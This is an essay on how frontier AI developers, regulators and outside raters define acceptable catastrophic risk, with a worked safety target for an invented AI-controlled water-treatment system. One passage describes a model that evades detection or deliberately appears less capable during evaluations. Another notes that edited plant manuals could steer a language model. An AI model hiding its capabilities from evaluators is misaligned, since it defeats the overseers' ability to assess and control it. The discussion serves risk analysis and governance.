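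Ratings can also depend on one another. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. In its August report, Anthropic raised the rating for a group of models that included Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 in a different configuration. The comparison with Fable 5 therefore supports Opus 5's "very low" rating much less than it did in July.

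METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of this work. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support the claim, though this does not show that the risk is high.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that passes the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

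A rating also depends on whether the safeguards were working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August document disclosed eleven months of chats without the filters. If one chat in a billion gave someone decisive help with a weapon, the chance of at least one such case among the 133 million would be about 12%. The real chance may be far lower, because the users were contractors, not anonymous members of the public. But the example shows why a rating should state how much use it assumes and which safeguards it relies on.

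### Capability tiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's governance framework defines its failure event most clearly of the four. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 300 would exceed the law's figure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI gives its figures only as examples of what the framework covers.

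The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would fall below that threshold but count under the other document. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but a safety target needs a single definition of failure.

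The company also reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not give a maximum acceptable probability. Its rule is not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and outsiders can't tell whether 1% a year would be acceptable.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has not defined tiers for manipulation. For cyberattacks, a Tier 2 model gives small groups a substantial advantage, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The tiers are capability thresholds, so they do not correspond to particular levels of risk.

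It can also be hard to tell which loss-of-control tier a model is in, because a Tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A cooperative model might demonstrate this ability when asked, but an uncooperative one could use it to appear to be in Tier 1. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

Two of OpenAI's practices would belong in any good target. OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out. It also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. If OpenAI published those conditions in advance, they could serve as rules for suspending a safety claim.

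Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its cyber threshold depends on the expected additional harm, but it still needs a limit on that harm. Increases of $10 million a year and $10 billion a year both count as additional harm, and people may disagree about where "severe" begins.

### Why a benchmark score is not a target

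xAI's 2025 framework allowed a model's release if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests it should refuse. It also required the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they do not believe when under pressure. Anyone with the test questions can check these limits, which is a real advantage over "acceptable" or "low".

The first limit is a failure rate per request, so the yearly risk depends on how many requests people make. Suppose a model answers each dangerous request 5% of the time, independently. A person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, and one who tries 60 times has a 95% chance. If the model instead always answers the same few dangerous requests and refuses the rest, repeating a refused request won't help, but everyone who makes one of those few will get an answer.

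Improving the score may reduce the danger less than it seems. For example, 1,000 people who seriously want to build a weapon, each trying 60 times a year, would make 60,000 attempts a year.

| Benchmark answer rate | People who get an answer | Yearly risk if each answer adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster | Yearly risk if it adds one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 950 | 0.1% | 9% |
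| 1% | About 450 | 0.05% | 4% |

Improving the benchmark result fivefold only halves the risk. How much an answer changes the chance of disaster matters far more, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

The limit also lacks a confidence level. If a tester sends 200 requests and the model answers five, the measured rate is 2.5%, well within xAI's limit. But the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5.2%. Even that bound doesn't apply to attackers, who would look for different requests.

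Developers can also drop numerical criteria. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version omitted. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for accepting risk, using measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The developer must include a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the estimate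 in words rather than numbers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach more closely.

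The code and both laws contain numbers, but they set no maximum probability of catastrophe and no period over which one would apply. European officials can challenge a developer's reasons for accepting a risk, though they have no official figure to measure it against. SB 53, the California law, lets the developer decide how much risk to accept. A company that openly accepted a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe could meet the law's framework requirement, while a company that promised 0.1% and exceeded it could face a fine. The law therefore makes frameworks easier to enforce but may also encourage developers to keep them vague.

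### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others reviewed all the scores. The median overall score was 18% and the highest was 34%.

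The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis and evaluation | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C | C+ |
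| Meta | 21% | 27% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | F | D |

The risk analysis and evaluation column is the most relevant to safety targets because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would measure that risk. Anthropic's overall lead comes from governance and safeguards, not from this area. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining the risk they would accept. One criterion allowed a description in words, such as a scenario the company would not tolerate, so missing numbers alone do not explain the low scores. Many frameworks used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could check.

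SaferAI also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by borrowing from one another, but to set a proper target they would have to go beyond anything their competitors have published.

The two assessments have different weaknesses. SaferAI graded documents, not behaviour, and didn't judge whether a commitment was a good one, so a company could score well with a clearly defined but reckless limit. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Its marks for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. The Safety Index is more recent, but nobody can reproduce its result because its experts chose their own weights and their individual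 grades are confidential, whereas SaferAI published its reasons for every score.

The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has argued that developers' frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. A developer that releases a model because it scored below a threshold assumes at least three things: that the test would have revealed the capability, that the threshold is low enough, and that nobody will make the model more capable later. If the developer is 95% confident in each assumption, the chance that at least one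 is wrong could be as high as 15%, which is far too high to support a 0.1% limit on the risk of disaster unless a wrong assumption would rarely lead to one.

MIRI's objection applies less to Anthropic's current policy, which avoids some unjustified confidence by promising less. Anthropic now states that it cannot guarantee safety against attackers who adapt or against AI that may learn to manipulate tests. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

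### The developers' reasons for avoiding numbers

Developers' main reason for not giving a number is that they cannot estimate the risk well enough. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that the danger of AI helping individuals obtain weapons of mass destruction could not be "quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". This is true, particularly of biological weapons. But calling a risk "very low" is also a claim about probability, and it needs the same evidence as a number. A developer could publish a wide range, such as 0.001% to 1% a year. This would show readers how little anyone knows, and a regulator might reasonably conclude that the top of the range was too high.

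Journalists and politicians may repeat only the middle of a published range, which would make a guess look like a measurement. This risk is a good reason to publish the range and the assumptions together, and to treat the result as weaker evidence than a test, but it does not justify using a label without explaining what it means.

Anthropic also argues that detailed rules become outdated. It has found specific lists of future safeguards too rigid, and it revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026. One sign of crossing that threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. These difficulties are a reason not to fix tests and safeguards years in advance, but a limit on the probability of a catastrophe specifies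 neither. Shaffer could likewise set a survival target without knowing how many animals each species would need.

A third reason is that the public's risk depends on several companies. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. If five developers each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe and one pauses for a year, their combined contribution that year falls only from 1 percentage point to 0.8, assuming the other four add the same risk as before.

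| What the paused developer's customers do | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Stop using AI | 0.8% |
| Move to rivals that are equally risky per customer | 1.0% |
| Move to rivals that are three times as risky per customer | 1.4% |

Ignoring the effect on research, a pause raises total risk only if the share of customers who move, multiplied by how many times riskier the rivals are, is more than one. The argument can therefore be correct, but checking it requires estimating the risk from each company. It gives a company a reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but no reason to keep quiet about how much risk the company itself adds.

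Anthropic partly accepts this distinction in its policy. It promises to report the absolute risk from its models and to admit when that risk is significant, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Adding a probability range to that report would not commit Anthropic to a pause.

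The commercial reasons for not publishing a number are harder to answer. If one company publishes a number, critics and courts can use it against that company, while its rivals can continue to call their risks acceptable. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to report its estimated yearly probability of the same failure event, with a range and the main assumptions. As a smaller first step, developers could agree on what probabilities "low" and "very low" stand for.

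## A worked target from first draft to verdict

A water company wants an AI system to control chemical dosing and valves at its 50 treatment plants. The first draft of its safety target reads "the system will be safe". This example is invented, but real plants already use AI this way. AWWA (2025), the American water utilities' association, reported after a visit to Hwaseong in South Korea that AI controls inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration at the plant there. The plant's owner planned to extend the technology to 43 plants, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*.

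In the invented system, a language model reads sensor data, maintenance notes and weather reports, then sends settings to the pumps and valves.

### From "safe" to a target

Nobody could show that the company had missed its first draft, because people can disagree about what "safe" means. The second draft is more precise:

> The probability that the AI system causes any of the 50 plants to release unsafe water over the next ten years must be at most 1%. The limit covers equipment faults, unusual conditions such as floods, malicious instructions and malicious updates. It excludes physical sabotage, contamination in the pipes beyond the plants, and attacks on plant equipment that neither use nor mislead the AI system.

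"Unsafe water" here means water that breaches a legal health limit when it enters the public supply. The company counts breaches rather than illnesses because sensors and laboratory samples can reveal a breach much sooner than doctors can trace an illness to a plant, which may take weeks.

"Because of the AI system" means that the release would not have happened if the plant's ordinary controls had been running instead. For example, if the AI causes a release by acting on a reading from a broken chlorine sensor, the release counts only if the ordinary controls would have prevented it despite the same reading.

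The last exclusion leaves out a real danger. In July 2026, attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of industrial controllers at American water utilities, and some plants lost pressure or flooded, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). This target excludes such attacks because they could succeed at a plant with no AI. The company's customers still face them, so the company needs a separate target for them.

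### Dividing the permitted 1%

The company allows 0.5% for equipment faults and unusual conditions, and 0.5% for malicious instructions and updates. Each half also has to cover unlisted causes of the same kind. The equal split is arbitrary, but it makes sense to separate accidents from attacks because evidence about the risk of one is of little use in estimating the risk of the other.

Fifty plants running for ten years accumulate 500 plant-years, so the accident half allows

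0.005 / 500 = 10⁻⁵ releases per plant-year

By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 plant-years without a release. With 50 plants, that is 6,000 years.

The company can't replace that record with the data it used to build the system. K-water's AI, for example, was trained on three years of data, and a record that short will usually miss a rare flood.

### Adding an automatic shut-off

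The company therefore adds a shut-off to each plant. It has its own sensors at the outlet and closes the outlet valve if the water's chlorine, acidity or cloudiness leaves a safe range. It contains no AI and has no network connection. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

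Each time the AI would otherwise have released unsafe water, it places a demand on the shut-off. If the shut-off fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the AI may cause one demand per 100 plant-years:

10⁻² demands per plant-year × 10⁻³ failures per demand = 10⁻⁵ releases per plant-year

The company now has two smaller claims to test, each at 95% confidence. The shut-off must pass 2,995 tests without a failure, which would take just over ten days at five minutes per test. The AI must run for 300 plant-years without a demand, or six years at 50 plants. Each claim carries a 5% risk of error, so the combined risk is at most 10% and the company can have at least 90% confidence in both claims together. For 95% overall, it would need 97.5% for each, which takes 3,688 tests and about 369 plant-years.

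The calculation assumes that the tests of the shut-off resemble the demands the AI will cause. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo examine what happens when the two differ. Suppose 2,695 of the tests simulate too much chlorine and 300 simulate too little, but the AI makes the two mistakes equally often. The shut-off could pass every test and still miss 1% of the cases with too little chlorine. That is 0.5% of all demands, five times the limit.

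The company must also check that the shut-off is independent of the AI. A flood might make the water so cloudy that the AI's sensors and the shut-off's both give wrong readings. Designers can be wrong about what their equipment depends on. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. The water company's assessor should cut the plant's network, clock signal and main power one at a time and see whether the shut-off still works.

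Closing the outlet can lower the pressure in the pipes, and the FBI and EPA warn that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep in. Each plant therefore needs a reserve of treated water to maintain the pressure while staff restore the ordinary controls. If someone drinks contaminated water because the shut-off closed and the reserve ran out, that should count as a failure under the target, even though the contamination happened beyond the plant.

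### Why the ten-year claim still fails

The shut-off reduces the evidence needed from 6,000 years to six, but the company would have to leave the AI unchanged for those six years and then for the ten years the target covers. No AI company is likely to support a model for 16 years. Leaving the model unchanged could also make it less safe. CISA warns that models can become less accurate as plants change and new kinds of data arrive, and recommends regular updates.

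The half for malicious instructions and updates has a more serious problem, because six years without a successful attack may mean only that nobody competent tried. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes malware written to raise chlorine levels at Israeli water plants. A programming error made it delete itself before it could do so. If it had reached a plant, the plant could have recorded another day without a failure. Future attackers may be more competent, because AI models could make up for their ignorance of water treatment. An intruder who broke into nine Mexican government bodies used commercial models for much of the technical work.

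Attackers can also reach many plants at once. On 28 July 2026, Minnesota officials revealed that a cyberattack had targeted more than 30 water systems in the state (ABC News, *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say*, 2026). The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network equipment from outside suppliers, which may have let attackers repeat a successful attack. The invented company's 50 plants run the same AI system, so a malicious update could reach them all in one night. For this threat, a year of operation at all 50 plants therefore provides closer to one year of evidence than 50.

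Hired attackers could not supply the missing evidence either. If the company expects one serious attempt a year, verifying even a limit of 0.5% a year, ten times looser than the ten-year draft implies, would require 598 separate teams to try and fail.

### A one-year redraft

The company can't keep its model unchanged for 16 years, but it might be able to for 19 months. It therefore shortens the horizon to one year and allows a 0.5% chance of an accident in that year. The 50 plants accumulate 50 plant-years, so the permitted accident rate per plant-year is ten times higher than before.

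| | Ten years, no shut-off | Ten years, with shut-off | One year, with shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted releases | 1 per 100,000 plant-years | 1 per 100,000 plant-years | 1 per 10,000 plant-years |
| Permitted demands | Not applicable | 1 per 100 plant-years | 1 per 10 plant-years |
| Clean operation needed | 300,000 plant-years | 300 plant-years | 30 plant-years |
| Time at 50 plants | 6,000 years | 6 years | About 7 months |

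The seven months of clean operation would be a trial on the public water supply. The company can limit the danger by ending the trial at the first demand. If demands arrive one at a time, the chance of a release during the trial is then at most about one in 1,000, however bad the AI is. Running the trial at only ten plants would expose fewer people but take three years.

A limit on demands can also support the accident claim after the trial. Bishop shows that if operators stop every copy of a program after each dangerous failure and try to repair it, the expected number of accidents has a ceiling that does not depend on how often the program fails. That ceiling depends on the number of faults in the program, which nobody can count in a language model. The company can instead remove the AI for the rest of the year after its fifth demand. If the shut-off misses at most one demand in 1,000,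 the chance of a release is then at most 5 × 0.001, or 0.5%, even if the AI is much worse than the trial suggested.

This rule depends heavily on the shut-off and on someone acting between demands. A flood that reached 20 plants in an afternoon could cause 20 demands before anyone intervened. In principle, a limit of five demands over a whole decade would also support the original accident target, but later versions of the AI could make kinds of mistake that the shut-off's tests did not include.

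The one-year target is easier to verify partly because it is less strict. Over ten years of renewals, its accident limit adds up to about 4.9%, compared with 0.5% in the ten-year draft. If attacks add another 0.5% a year, the total reaches 9.6%.

If the regulator halved the accident limit at each renewal to limit this total, the company would have enough evidence for three years, provided that it kept the same model and recorded no demands. In the fourth year, it would need 240 plant-years of clean operation but would have only 180. If it switched to a new model, it would have to start collecting evidence from zero.

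### The final wording

> The probability that the AI system causes any of the company's 50 plants to supply people with unsafe water in the 12 months after approval must be at most 1%. Accidents, including equipment faults and unusual conditions, may contribute at most 0.5%, and malicious instructions and updates at most 0.5%. Water is unsafe if it breaches a legal health limit. The AI system is the cause if the breach would not have happened with the plant's ordinary controls running. Contamination that follows a closure by the shut-off counts if the AI system caused the closure. The target excludes physical sabotage, other contamination beyond the plants, and attacks on plant equipment that neither use nor mislead the AI system. The company must set separate targets for these. The evidence must support each of the two 0.5% limits with at least 90% confidence. After any demand on the shut-off,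 all 50 plants return to their ordinary controls until engineers have corrected the cause. After the fifth demand, the AI system stays out of service for the rest of the year. Approval ends if anyone changes the model, its tools, its permissions or the shut-off. Before each renewal, the company must publish the total risk it has permitted since the AI system first entered service.

The rule about ordinary controls works only if staff can still use them. The FBI and EPA found that the damage in the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and they recommend practicing it regularly. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so practice matters more at a plant that uses AI.

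### The verdict

Suppose the shut-off passes its 2,995 tests, the AI completes its 30 plant-years without a demand, and the assessor finds no important difference between the tests and real use.

| Part of the target | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Failure event | Clear, provided that the company takes water samples without relying on the AI |
| Probability from accidents | Supported for this version of the AI, as long as no common cause defeats both the AI and the shut-off |
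| Probability from attacks | Not supported |
| Horizon | Short enough to test, but the risk accumulates with each renewal |
| Threats | Clear, but customers remain exposed to the excluded threats until the company sets targets for them |
| Confidence | 90% for accidents, with no defensible figure for attacks |

The company has written a good target but has not shown that it meets it. Strong evidence about accidents can't make up for the missing evidence about attacks, since either could cause a release. The regulator should therefore not approve the AI for direct control.

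The company could reduce the risk of attack by giving the AI less freedom. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a research system for a water-treatment testbed, a language model can choose only how much water to drain from a tank and for how long. Closing every route of attack is still hard. The system also adds passages from the plant's manual to the model's instructions, so someone who could edit the manual might be able to influence the model.

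Alternatively, the AI could recommend settings for an operator to approve. CISA's guidance favours keeping a person involved in this way. The safety claim would then depend on how often operators notice bad advice, and the company would have to test that too.

### Faults to look for in someone else's target

- The failure event depends on a word such as "safe" or "severe", so two investigators could reach different verdicts on the same incident.
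- The probability has no clear scope. A limit of 1% for each plant would allow about a 39% chance of a failure somewhere among 50 independent plants.
- The developer will change the system before it can collect the evidence, or before the horizon ends.
- An excluded threat can still hurt people, and nobody else has agreed to deal with it.
- Accidents and attacks share one limit, and all the evidence is about accidents.
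- The calculation multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, but nobody has looked for an event that would defeat both.
- The tests contain a different mix of cases from real use.
- The emergency response has dangers of its own, such as a loss of water pressure, that the target leaves out.
- Each piece of evidence has a confidence level, but nobody has worked out the confidence in all of them together.
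- Every renewal grants a new risk allowance, and nobody adds up the total.
- The developer alone decides when an incident is serious enough to stop the system.
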